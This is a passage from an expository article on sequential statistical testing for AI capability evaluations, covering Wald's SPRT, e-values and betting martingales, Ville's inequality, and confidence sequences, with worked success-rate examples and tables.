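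The theorem requires independent runs with the same success rate, and hypotheses that are exact rates chosen beforehand. Evaluations do not always meet these conditions. The result concerns averages, so a single evaluation may still run long. It also compares tests by their actual error rates, not their targets. Wald's limits give error rates of 3.4% and 4.5% in the example, so a test that used the full 5% for each could be shorter. Fischer and Ramdas shorten the test by enlarging each step of the ratio to make up for the evidence that overshoot would waste. In their simulations, this kept both error rates below their targets and needed fewer observations than Wald's version.

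### What each decision supports

Real models rarely have a success rate of exactly 10% or 30%. The following table shows how the test behaves at other rates, using Wald's limits of 19 and 0.053.

| True success rate | Test chooses 10% | Test chooses 30% | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 17 |
| 10% | 96.6% | 3.4% | 25 |
| 15% | 79% | 21% | 35 |
| 20% | 42% | 58% | 36 |
| 30% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 20 |

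If the test ends in favor of 30%, the evaluator can make the positive claim that the model's rate is above 10%. A model at 10% would produce this result only 3.4% of the time, and a model with a lower rate would produce it even less often. The result does not establish that the rate is close to 30%.

A result in favor of 10% over 30% is good evidence that the success rate is below 30%, but not that it is below 10%. A model at 15% gets this result 79% of the time. Twelve straight failures are enough to end the test, and a model with a success rate of exactly 10% fails twelve times in a row 28% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 10%, the evaluator would have to compare 10% with a lower rate, such as 2%, and would then need 35 straight failures.

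For a model at 20%, the ratio's upward and downward moves almost cancel on average, so it drifts until chance carries it across a limit. The outcome is close to a coin flip, and repeating the evaluation might well reverse it. The test is also slowest here, taking more than 50 runs in 22% of evaluations and more than 100 in about 4%. Similarly, in Ramdas and Wang's coin example, when the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the SPRT chooses each hypothesis about half the time and averages 234.5 tosses.

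*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, observes that sequential methods may need almost the full benchmark to distinguish two models with similar performance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that stopping points differ between repetitions, which can make results harder to reproduce.

Alpha and beta only concern models at 10% and 30%, so neither verdict is strictly an error for a 20% model. Whether either verdict is acceptable depends on why the evaluator chose 30%. By testing 10% against 30%, the evaluator has agreed to accept either verdict for rates in between. An evaluator who would mind missing a 20% model should compare 10% with 20% instead. By Wald's formula, the averages then rise from 23 and 17 runs to 72 and 60.

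### A maximum number of runs

The SPRT has no upper limit on its length, although it is certain to end eventually. An evaluator with a fixed budget can set a maximum length, but must also decide what to report if the test reaches it.

The safest choice is to call the result inconclusive. This cannot increase either error rate, because it only removes decisions that the full test would have made later. With a maximum of 50 runs, 5.5% of evaluations are inconclusive for a model at 10%, 22% for one at 20% and 5% for one at 30%.

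Some evaluators may prefer to force a decision at run 50, choosing a rate of 30% if the ratio is above 1 and 10% otherwise. The table of stopping points then no longer guarantees the error rates. The false positive rate rises from 3.2% to 4.1%, and the risk of missing a 30% model rises to 5.9%, above its 5% target. Evaluators who force a decision therefore have to recalculate the error rates and tighten the limits.

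In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss looked for the test with the smallest average length at the worst possible true rate, instead of at the two rates being compared. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) gives an example that tests a success rate of 30% against 50%, with both error rates at 5% and a maximum of 150 runs. At its slowest, a Kiefer–Weiss design averages 45.2 runs, compared with 50.8 for an SPRT with the same error rates and 56.9 for one with Wald's approximate limits. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) describes how to calculate such designs for success-or-failure data. They suit evaluators who expect a model's true rate to fall between the two rates, but they are somewhat slower than the SPRT when it doesn't.

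### Choosing alpha and beta

Equal error rates are a convention. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald let the investigator decide which risks of a wrong decision are acceptable. If missing a dangerous capability is worse than a false alarm, beta should be smaller than alpha.

Medicine offers a precedent for setting different error rates for harm and benefit. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors widely believed would save lives after a heart attack, and found that two of them increased deaths. When the investigators continued with a third drug, they allowed a 5% error rate for concluding that it was harmful but only 2.5% for concluding that it was beneficial, according to SISCER, so they were more willing to raise a false alarm about harm than to endorse a useless drug.

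If the evaluator can quantify the harm from each kind of mistake, a rough calculation can replace guesswork. Halving beta roughly halves the lower limit, and a model at 10% then needs about 6 more runs on average to reach it (ln 2 divided by 0.116). Halving alpha adds about 4.5 runs on average for a model at 30%. Each further halving adds roughly the same number of runs but brings a smaller benefit.

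Suppose a run costs $400, close to the median for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range. Suppose also that a false alarm costs $50,000, a miss costs $1 million, and the evaluator thinks rates of 10% and 30% equally likely beforehand. Halving beta from 5% to 2.5% saves an average of $25,000 in misses if the model's rate is 30% and adds about $2,400 in runs if it is 10%, so it is worthwhile. The saving from halving beta equals the added cost when beta is about 0.5%. For alpha, the break-even point is about 7%.

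With those error rates, the test needs 21 straight failures to choose 10%, up from 12, while three straight successes are still enough to choose 30%. By Wald's formula, a model at 10% takes about 40 runs instead of 23, and a model at 30% takes about as long as before. The extra runs reduce the chance of mistaking a capable model for a weak one.

Nobody can price a catastrophe with much confidence, so the dollar figures are weak, but the calculation depends mainly on the ratio between the cost of a run and the cost of a mistake. If a miss costs ten times more than assumed, beta should be ten times smaller, which adds only about 20 runs for a model with a 10% success rate. A very small beta is therefore worth the extra runs when the losses are large, though it only protects against missing a model with a success rate of 30% or more.

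### Rates estimated from the same runs

The proof fails if evaluators replace the 30% with the model's observed success rate, which they may want to do because they often have no particular alternative in mind. The error is limited because the probabilities of all possible sequences under a fixed rate add up to 1. If the evaluator picks the best-fitting rate for each sequence after seeing it, the total can be far greater than 1.

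If the first run succeeds, the observed rate is 100% and the likelihood ratio against 10% is 1/0.1 = 10. If it fails, the observed rate is zero and the ratio is 1/0.9 = 1.11. For a model with a true success rate of exactly 10%, the average ratio after one run is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2, whereas with a fixed alternative it is always 1. Two straight successes give a ratio of 100 and end the test, compared with a ratio of 9 in the original version.

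Worse, the ratio can never fall below 1, because the observed rate always fits the data at least as well as 10% does. The test therefore cannot reach its lower limit and stops only when it rejects 10%, so the evaluator is again sampling to a foregone conclusion.

Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, describe a milder version of this mistake. Their method generates answers to a question until one answer seems to be the model's dominant choice. The version based on Wald's test sets the two rates from the first four responses and estimates them again whenever a different answer takes the lead. They report that this works well in practice but acknowledge that Wald's guarantee does not apply, because the hypotheses keep changing with the data. They also blame checking the ratio after every response, which is mistaken because Wald's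 test is designed to be checked after every observation.

A separate set of pilot runs avoids the problem. If the model succeeds in 4 of 10 pilot runs, the evaluator can fix the alternative at 40%, start the ratio again at 1 and leave the pilot results out of it. A poor guess makes the test slower or more likely to miss the capability, but it does not raise the false positive rate. The evaluator can also update the alternative during the test, as long as the rate used for each run depends only on earlier runs. The ratio still averages 1 for a model with a 10% success rate, which makes it an e-value, and an upper limit of 1/α keeps the false positive rate at or below α.

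## E-values and tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Wald's likelihood ratio averages 1 when the null hypothesis is true, which controls the false positive rate however often an evaluator checks the results. An e-value is any non-negative measure of evidence whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Ramdas and Wang note that the term is about five years old, although the idea goes back to work on gambling in the 1930s. With e-values, an evaluator doesn't need a second success rate to test against. The evaluator can also stop the evaluation for any reason, without planning when in advance, and another team can continue it later.

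### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose a bettor doubts that a model's success rate is 10% or less. The bettor starts with $1 and bets on success before each run. Fair odds at a 10% success rate are nine to one, so each dollar staked returns $10 if the run succeeds (the dollar plus $9 in winnings) and nothing if it fails.

A bettor who stakes 20% of their money keeps 80% in reserve. A success therefore leaves them with 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what they had, and a failure leaves them with 0.8 times. In general, each run multiplies the bettor's wealth by

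1 + L(Y − 0.10)

where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and L sets the size of the bet. The stake is L/10 of current wealth, so a 20% stake means L = 2.

If the model's true success rate is p, the average multiplier with L = 2 is 2.8p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 2p. This equals 1 for a model with a 10% success rate and is less than 1 for a weaker model. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence against the null. Four successes and five failures, in any order, turn $1 into 2.8⁴ × 0.8⁵ ≈ $20.14.

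The same formula works when Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as partial credit for a task, and the null hypothesis is that the average score is at most 0.10. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that the bet needs no other assumption about how the scores are distributed.

### E-values, test martingales and e-processes

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, by Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, formalizes the betting picture. An e-value is a non-negative quantity, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 under every probability distribution that the null hypothesis allows. For example, the bettor's wealth after exactly nine runs is an e-value.

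A test martingale follows the wealth over time. It starts at 1, never becomes negative and, under the null hypothesis, satisfies

E[Wₙ | results of the first n − 1 runs] = Wₙ₋₁

so the expected wealth after the next run equals the present wealth. With L = 2, the bettor's wealth is a test martingale if the success rate is exactly 10%. If the rate is lower, the expected wealth falls with each run, which makes it a test supermartingale.

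An e-process is a non-negative sequence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the results so far. Every test martingale and test supermartingale is an e-process. For complicated null hypotheses there may be no useful test martingale, but an evaluator can bet separately against each distribution the hypothesis allows and report the smallest wealth, which is also an e-process.

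Calculating a new e-value after every run does not always produce an e-process. For example, suppose a measure equals 10 if the latest run succeeded and 0 if it failed. For a model with a 10% success rate, the measure averages 1 after each run, so it is a valid e-value. But an evaluator who stops at the first success will always report 10. The bettor's wealth avoids this problem because it carries forward the losses from earlier runs.

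### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a bettor at fair odds is unlikely ever to become rich. If W is an e-process for a true null hypothesis, then

P(Wₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To prove it for the bettor, suppose they quit when their wealth reaches 1/α or after run N, whichever comes first. Quitting is the same as staking nothing from then on, which multiplies wealth by 1. Every run therefore multiplies wealth by a factor that averages at most 1, whatever happened before, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Let π be the probability that the bettor reaches 1/α by run N. Their final wealth is at least 1/α with probability π and never below zero, so its expected value is at least π/α. That value can't exceed 1, so π is at most α. This holds for every N, so the bound also holds with no limit on the number of runs.

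With an alpha of 5%, an evaluator can make the positive claim when wealth reaches 20. Because the inequality covers every run at once, the error rate stays at or below 5% even if the evaluator checks the wealth after each run and never sets an end date. The evaluator may also stop at any wealth below 20, for instance because the budget has run out, and report an inconclusive result.

The claim still stands if later runs bring the wealth back below 20, since the inequality limits the chance of ever reaching that level. However, only the current wealth is an e-value, because the highest wealth so far can have an expected value above 1. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites a result that tests based on an average of such peaks can exceed their stated error rate.

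### Bets for the positive and negative claims

With L = 2, the evaluator can make the positive claim if the model has 3 successes by run 3, 4 by run 9, 5 by run 14 or 6 by run 20. At run 50, the model needs 12 successes.

For the positive claim, L can be anywhere from 0 to 10. At L = 10 the bettor loses everything at the first failure. A larger L would make the bettor's wealth negative after a failure, which is not allowed. A negative L would be a bet on failure, which makes money when the success rate is below 10%, even though the null hypothesis is then true.

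For the negative claim, the null hypothesis is that the rate is 10% or more, so the bettor should bet on failure. L then lies between −1/0.9 (about −1.11) and 0. With L = −1, a failure multiplies wealth by 1.1 and a success multiplies it by 0.1. Wealth reaches 20 after 32 runs with no successes, 57 with one or 82 with two. An ordinary test with a fixed number of runs needs 29, 46 or 61 runs for the same numbers of successes. The most extreme bet, L = −1/0.9, also needs only 29 failures in a row, but a single success reduces wealth to zero.

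Losing the bet for one claim does not support the other. A bettor who stakes nothing ends with $1, whatever the model can do. Chugg and colleagues therefore treat e-values as evidence against a hypothesis but, except in special cases, not for one. An evaluator interested in both claims can run both bets on the same results, each with its own starting dollar. Unless the success rate is exactly 10%, only one of the two claims can be false, so each bet can use the full 5%.

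### How large a bet to make

Maximizing expected wealth is a poor way to choose the bet. For a model with a 30% success rate, staking everything triples the expected wealth with every run, but the bettor has a 70% chance of losing it all on the first. The usual rule, known as the Kelly criterion, is to maximize the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. If the true success rate is p, the best bet for the positive claim under this rule is L = (p − 0.10)/0.09.

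This formula gives L = 2 as the best bet for a model at 28%, and the resulting wealth is the likelihood ratio for 28% against 10%. The number of runs needed to reach a wealth of 20 is approximately ln 20 divided by the average growth per run.

| True success rate | Best L | Runs with best L | Runs with L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.56 | 245 | wealth tends to shrink |
| 20% | 1.11 | 67 | 109 |
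| 30% | 2.22 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 4.44 | 6 | 7 |

Betting too much can be worse than betting too little. With L = 2, wealth tends to shrink for any model with a success rate below about 18%. The evaluator will therefore probably never make the positive claim for a model with a 15% success rate, even though the claim would be true.

Evaluators don't know the true success rate, but they can spread their money over several bets. Suppose the bettor puts 25 cents into each of four accounts, with L set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. After four successes in nine runs, $1 in each account would have become $3.40, $7.70, $20.10 and $34.80, so the bettor has a total of $16.50, not yet enough for a claim. An average of e-values is always an e-value, even if they all come from the same runs. The total is always at least a quarter of what the whole dollar would have become in the best account. For a model with a 30%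 success rate, making up a factor of four takes about nine more runs. Khosravi and Huo use a mixture of five stakes to compare models. A Bayes factor averages over possible success rates in a similar way.

The evaluator can also estimate the success rate from earlier runs and choose the next bet accordingly. The evaluator might begin with a guess of 20%, weight it as five imaginary runs (one success and four failures), and update it after every real run. If the estimate falls below 10%, the evaluator stakes nothing until it recovers. Four successes in nine runs would turn $1 into $10.50. That is less than the fixed bet with L = 2 earned, because the early bets were based on a poor guess. However, this method adapts to models for which L = 2 would be a bad choice. In either method, a run's result must not influence the bet on that run.

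### Optional continuation

E-values allow a team to extend an evaluation because the first results were promising. Suppose a team makes 15 runs with L = 2 and gets 4 successes. Its wealth is 5.3, which is inconclusive, as is the ordinary p-value of 5.6%. A second team hears of this, makes 10 more runs with the same bet, and gets 3 successes, which would turn $1 into $4.60. The combined evidence is 5.3 × 4.6 = 24.3, which is enough for the positive claim at 5%.

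Multiplying is valid because the second team is in effect continuing to bet with the first team's money. The second team may study the first team's results and choose a different L before starting its own runs, but it must also inherit any losses. Both teams have to test the same null hypothesis, which becomes a problem if the second team changes the prompt or tools. The evaluator may average two e-values from the same runs but generally may not multiply them.

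P-values cannot be combined this way. Pooling the data and recalculating the p-value raises the error rate, just as adding runs after a near miss does. Chugg and colleagues note that researchers could convert each p-value to an e-value and multiply the e-values, but that this usually loses a lot of evidence. One standard formula, 1/(2√p), converts the first team's p-value of 5.6% to an e-value of 2.1, while betting directly gave 5.3.

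Researchers often extend studies in batches. Ramdas and colleagues recall a well-known psychology study that claimed benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect after about 25 subjects, then after 10 more, then 7, then 5. If the team had computed an e-value for each batch and multiplied them, it could have checked after every batch and kept the test valid.

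### Choosing only the best results

The guarantee fails if the evaluator picks the largest of several e-values after seeing them. In the mixture above, the account with L = 4 grew the most, to $34.80 per dollar. An evaluator who reported only that figure would be claiming to have put all the money there from the start. Ramdas and colleagues stress that researchers must choose which e-values to average, and their weights, without looking at the results.

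Selecting among separate series of runs causes the same problem. Suppose ten teams each make two runs of a model with a true success rate of exactly 10%, and each team bets with L = 4. A success multiplies wealth by 4.6 and a failure by 0.6, so a team finishes with $0.36, $2.76 or $21.16. A team can make a claim only if both runs succeed, which has a 1% chance. But the chance that at least one of the ten teams can make a claim is 9.6%, and the best of the ten results averages 4.2, far above the permitted 1.

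Leaving out failed series can be worse. If someone multiplies only the e-values of teams that finished above 1, the product reaches 20 in 34% of cases. Leaving out a failed series is equivalent to replacing its e-value, which was below 1, with 1.

Multiplying or averaging all ten results would keep the error rate at or below 5%. Similarly, an evaluator who abandons a losing series and starts again can't use a new dollar each time, but can plan for restarts by dividing the first dollar among several series in advance.

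### The cost in extra runs

Evaluators who bet need stronger results after a given number of runs than those who planned to test only at that point. Four successes in nine runs give a p-value of 0.8% if the evaluator planned exactly nine runs, but only just support a claim at the 5% level with the L = 2 bet. If exactly one run in five succeeds, 40 runs are enough for an ordinary test planned at that length. An evaluator who bets needs 70 runs with a bet suited to a 20% success rate, and 110 with L = 2.

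These comparisons leave out the runs that early stopping saves. The next table compares a single test after 50 runs with a betting test that uses L = 2 and stops when its e-value reaches 20 or after 50 runs, whichever comes first.

| True success rate | Positive claim, single test | Positive claim, bet | Average runs, bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 49 |
| 20% | 55.6% | 47.9% | 37 |
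| 30% | 96.0% | 92.8% | 21 |

For a model at 30%, the bettor gives up about 3 percentage points of power (the chance of making a true claim) and saves 29 runs on average. For a model at 20%, the bettor gives up about 8 points and saves 13 runs. The bettor's error rate is 3.1%, well below the 13.5% of an ordinary test repeated after every run. If the 50 runs end inconclusively, the bettor can continue with more runs.

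Anytime-valid tests have a disadvantage of similar size on language model benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighboring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. An anytime-valid test left five of nine pairs unresolved, one more than a fixed-sample test. Khosravi and Huo used e-processes to rank the top twenty models on each of six benchmarks. At a single planned look halfway through, their method established at least as many differences between models as the strongest fixed-sample method on five benchmarks, and trailed by 4 percentage points on the sixth. They acknowledge that fixed-sample methods do better when the planned look comes early.

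### Criticisms of e-values

The most common complaint about e-values is that they are too conservative. The proof of Ville's inequality uses only the average of the wealth, so the actual error rate is usually below the limit. In a simulation by Khosravi and Huo with six equally good models and 200 looks, their method made a false statement in 1.6% of evaluations, against a limit of 5%. The ordinary methods they tested did so in 30% to 51%, so those methods gained power without controlling the error rate. According to Ramdas and Wang, methods based on e-processes are the only admissible ones for anytime-valid inference, meaning that no other valid method is uniformly better. An ordinary test is the better choice for an evaluator who will look only once.

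Chugg and colleagues point out that e-values also let an evaluator choose the significance level after seeing the data, which partly offsets the lower power. An evaluator who planned to use an alpha of 5% and gets an e-value of 100 can report the claim at 1% instead. E-values still limit the expected loss from errors after such a change, but ordinary p-values do not.

A second criticism is that the strength of the evidence depends on the bet. The same nine runs gave e-values from 3.4 to 34.8, depending on L. Chugg and colleagues reply that analysts can often choose among several p-values too, and that Bayes factors depend on a prior. They concede that the choice is somewhat clearer for p-values, because statisticians mostly agree that the best test is the most powerful one but agree less that e-values should be chosen for fast growth.

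The person choosing the bet may prefer a particular answer. A developer who would rather not find a dangerous capability could set L to 0.01, and wealth would then take about 1,500 runs to reach 20 for a model with a 30% success rate. Choosing a small L can prevent a positive claim, but it can't produce a negative one, which requires winning the opposite bet. It would still be sensible for evaluators to publish L, or their planned mixture, before the first run.

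### Ranking language models with SERPANT

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to rankings based on human preferences. People see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The ranking method, SERPANT, tests for each pair of models whether people prefer one to the other, and updates an e-process as votes arrive. It uses past results to decide which models to compare next, in a kind of tournament, so that more votes go to the pairs that are hardest to separate.

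The main result is that the probability of ever making a false claim about any pair stays below alpha, however often someone checks the ranking, so the organizers can stop paying for votes as soon as the ranking is clear enough. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT accounts for the number of comparisons by dividing alpha equally among all ordered pairs. With 10 models there are 90 ordered pairs, so at an alpha of 5%, a claim requires a wealth of 1,800 instead of 20. Because wealth grows exponentially when the claim is true, reaching 1,800 takes only about 2.5 times as many votes for a given pair as reaching 20.

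SERPANT's guarantee does not automatically extend to benchmarks with a fixed list of questions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to such benchmarks and tested it in simulations in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. The adapted method kept its error rate when the questions were interchangeable and independent, but it could report false differences when each model was better on some questions and worse on others, or when scores within the same dialogue depended on each other.

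The running example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and a model succeeds 20% of the time on the first 25 and never on the rest. Its average success rate is exactly 10%, so the positive claim is false. But an evaluator who bets with L = 2 and runs the tasks in order has a 28% chance of reaching 20 within the first 25. Ville's inequality doesn't apply, because the odds are fair only if each run has at most a 10% chance of success given the earlier results.

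If the evaluator instead draws a task at random for every run, each run has a 10% chance of success and the guarantee holds again. Khosravi and Huo use each question only once, in random order, and adjust the odds for the questions already used. Gao and colleagues repeat the whole benchmark, size their bets so that strong results on some questions can't outweigh weak ones on others, and check the ranking only after each complete repetition.

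## Confidence sequences for success rates and benchmark scores

An e-process measures the evidence against one claim about a model's success rate. An evaluator can compute an e-process for every possible rate and drop each rate once the evidence against it is strong enough. The rates that remain after each run form an interval, and the series of intervals is a confidence sequence. The idea goes back at least to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins.

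### One guarantee for all the intervals

Let p be the true success rate and Cₙ the interval after n runs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval satisfies

P(p is in Cₙ) ≥ 95%, for every n,

while a confidence sequence satisfies

P(p is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 95%.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence differs from an ordinary confidence interval by putting "for every n" inside the probability statement. Suppose 1,000 evaluators test the same model and recompute an ordinary 95% interval after every run. At most about 50 will have a wrong interval after run 20, and at most about 50 after run 50. But these won't all be the same evaluators, so the number who have had a wrong interval at some point keeps growing. With a confidence sequence, at most about 50 will ever have one. Ramdas and colleagues note an equivalent definition, that the interval has 95% coverage at whatever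 run the evaluator stops.

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, simulated evaluators who compared two equally good systems and stopped as soon as an ordinary 95% interval put the first ahead. They wrongly concluded that the first system was better in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations, but in none of 10,000 when they used a confidence sequence.

### Building a confidence sequence

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes the construction of a confidence sequence as many betting games played in parallel, one for each candidate rate. In each game, the bettor starts with $1 and gets odds that would be fair if that candidate were the true rate. At α = 5%, a candidate stays in the interval as long as the bettor's wealth in its game is below 1/α, or $20.

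One of these games has odds set by the true rate. By Ville's inequality, wealth in that game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping the true rate. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of candidate rates, because only dropping the true rate is an error.

As in the previous section, the bettor can estimate the success rate from earlier runs plus one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After s successes in n runs, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), and the bettor plays every game as if this estimate were correct. In the game for rate m, a success then multiplies the bettor's wealth by estimate/m, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − estimate)/(1 − m).

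Suppose a model fails once and then succeeds three times. The table shows the wealth in three of the games, and the interval of all candidates whose games still have wealth below $20.

| Run | Estimate before the run | Result | Game for 5% | Game for 10% | Game for 50% | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Failure | $0.53 | $0.56 | $1.00 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 2 | 33% | Success | $3.51 | $1.85 | $0.67 | 0.8% to 99.2% |
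| 3 | 50% | Success | $35.09 | $9.26 | $0.67 | 6.7% to 99.6% |
| 4 | 60% | Success | $421.05 | $55.56 | $0.80 | 14.3% to 99.7% |

The evaluator rules out the 5% candidate after the third run and the 10% candidate after the fourth, and can then claim that the success rate is above 10%.

In practice nobody needs to follow the games one by one. With this strategy, a rate m remains in the interval as long as

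(n + 1) × C(n, s) × m^s × (1 − m)^(n−s) > α.

This is the probability of exactly s successes in n runs, multiplied by n + 1.

The upper limit in the table rises from 97.5% to 99.7%, but the evaluator can ignore the rise. All the intervals contain the true rate at once with 95% probability, so their overlap does too. The evaluator can therefore always report the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit so far. If the intervals stop overlapping, either this is one of the 5% of evaluations in which some interval misses the true rate, or the success rate changed during the evaluation.

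### Why the intervals are wider

The next table compares an ordinary 95% interval with the confidence sequence when 12% of runs succeed.

| Successes | Runs | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 4.5% to 24.3% | 2.4% to 31.3% |
| 60 | 500 | 9.3% to 15.2% | 7.5% to 17.8% |
| 600 | 5,000 | 11.1% to 12.9% | 10.3% to 13.9% |

The confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval after 50 runs and almost twice as wide after 5,000. An ordinary interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Confidence sequences must shrink more slowly because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, their intervals have to extend at least about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors on each side. The narrowest possible sequences therefore shrink in proportion to √(ln ln n / n). *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic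 confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs limits that achieve this rate. The strategy above produces intervals that shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(ln n / n).

For evaluations of realistic length, the choice of construction matters far more than the difference between ln n and ln ln n. The simplest method splits α among all future looks and computes an ordinary interval at each look using that look's share. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests explanations of how neural networks work internally, gives look n a share of 6α/(π²n²). With a general-purpose formula for the width, the interval after 50 runs extends 35 percentage points on either side of the observed success rate. If a model failed every run, the upper limit would not fall to 10% until run 889.

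With the betting strategy above, 69 failures in a row are enough. That number is still high because the bettor starts with an estimate of 50% and wastes early bets on high success rates. The bettor could instead imagine one success and nine failures before the first run, which makes the first estimate 10%. The table shows how many runs each method needs to claim that the success rate is below 10%.

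| Successes | One planned test | Sequence starting at 50% | Sequence starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 69 | 46 |
| 1 | 46 | 94 | 70 |
| 2 | 61 | 116 | 90 |

The lower starting estimate delays very early positive claims, which now take five straight successes instead of two. By run 50 this disadvantage has gone, and both versions need 13 successes. (A single planned test needs 10.)

The imaginary runs amount to a Bayesian prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show that the coverage guarantee holds for any prior that gives every rate some weight, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data. A prior that better matches the true rate gives narrower intervals. Unlike Bayesian credible intervals, these intervals come with a guarantee about repeated evaluations.

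### A rule with three outcomes

A confidence sequence gives the evaluator a simple rule:

- If the lower limit rises above 10%, make the positive claim.
- If the upper limit falls below 10%, make the negative claim.
- If the evaluation ends before either happens, report an inconclusive result.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to decide whether a model's rate of false answers to a prompt is acceptable. Its limits are slightly too narrow to hold at every sample size, since at a true rate of 50% the observed share is certain to fall outside them eventually. The rule itself works with any valid confidence sequence.

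Either claim can be false only if the interval excludes the true rate, and the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%. That limit covers both claims together, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide beforehand which claim to pursue or how long to continue.

The same 5% also covers claims about other thresholds. After 60 successes in 500 runs, the evaluator can say that the success rate is above 7% and below 18%, even if nobody chose those thresholds in advance. This partly solves the problem of thresholds that move during an evaluation, as Google's alert thresholds may. A new threshold doesn't make the interval wrong, although choosing one to suit the results can still lead to a bad decision. The interval also makes an inconclusive result more informative. After 6 successes in 50 runs, the evaluator can't say whether the rate is above 10%, but can say that it is below 32%.

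An evaluator who cares only about one fixed threshold can get a stronger test by giving each limit its own alpha of 5%, as with the separate bets for and against success in the previous section. This is partly why the bet on failure needed only 32 straight failures. However, the range between two such limits has a guaranteed coverage of only 90%.

### Scores on a benchmark and rates over a wider population

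For a benchmark of many tasks, the evaluator has to decide which quantity the interval should cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the larger population of similar questions).

A benchmark score can be much less uncertain than the model's success rate on the wider population of tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 50 hacking tasks and it completes 6. Its score for that pass is exactly 12%, with no uncertainty. But if the 50 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the ordinary 95% interval for the model's success rate on all of them is 4.5% to 24.3%. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models can differ significantly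 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A threshold for a dangerous capability is usually about the wider population, since attackers don't restrict themselves to benchmark tasks. One way to extend a confidence sequence to that population is to divide alpha in two. Half covers the uncertainty about the benchmark score, and the other half, α₂, covers the difference between the benchmark and the population. With N tasks in the benchmark, the evaluator widens the interval on each side by

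√(ln(2/α₂) / (2N)).

More runs can't reduce this margin, because it depends only on the number of tasks. With 50 tasks and an α₂ of 2.5%, it is 21 percentage points. Even if a model failed every task, the benchmark would need at least 220 tasks for the upper limit to fall below 10%. The formula is conservative for success rates near zero, and an exact calculation would need fewer tasks, but a small benchmark would still limit what the results can show. The margin also assumes that the tasks are a random sample. If a benchmark's designers picked tasks that were interesting or easy to score, no formula can determine how far its results generalize.

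### Sampling without replacement

If the target is the benchmark score, the evaluator can run the tasks in random order and use each one only once. The odds in the betting games then have to change as the tasks run out. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and the candidate score is 10%, so the model would complete exactly 5 of them. The fair probability that it completes the first task is 5 in 50, or 10%. If it completes the first two, only three completable tasks can be left among the remaining 48, so the fair probability for the next task falls to 6.25%. If the model completes a sixth task, the evaluator can rule out the candidate score with certainty.

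Only the order of the tasks is random, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume nothing about how difficult the tasks are or how they vary. In one of their examples, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws the confidence sequence shows that most of the balls are green, and after all 1,000 draws it gives the exact numbers.

Sampling without replacement improves little on ordinary sampling until the evaluator has used a large part of the benchmark. By one of their formulas, it makes an interval about 5% narrower after 100 of 1,000 questions and 28% narrower after 500.

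Early stopping saves more when each model can stop separately. Khosravi and Huo used results from 395 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, to identify the top three models. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation for all 395 models, because most scored so far below the top three that a few questions were enough to rule them out. For the twenty highest-scoring models, it took 31%. An evaluator who compares many models with a 10% threshold can similarly expect to spend most of the runs on the few models close to it.

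### Choosing the most informative questions

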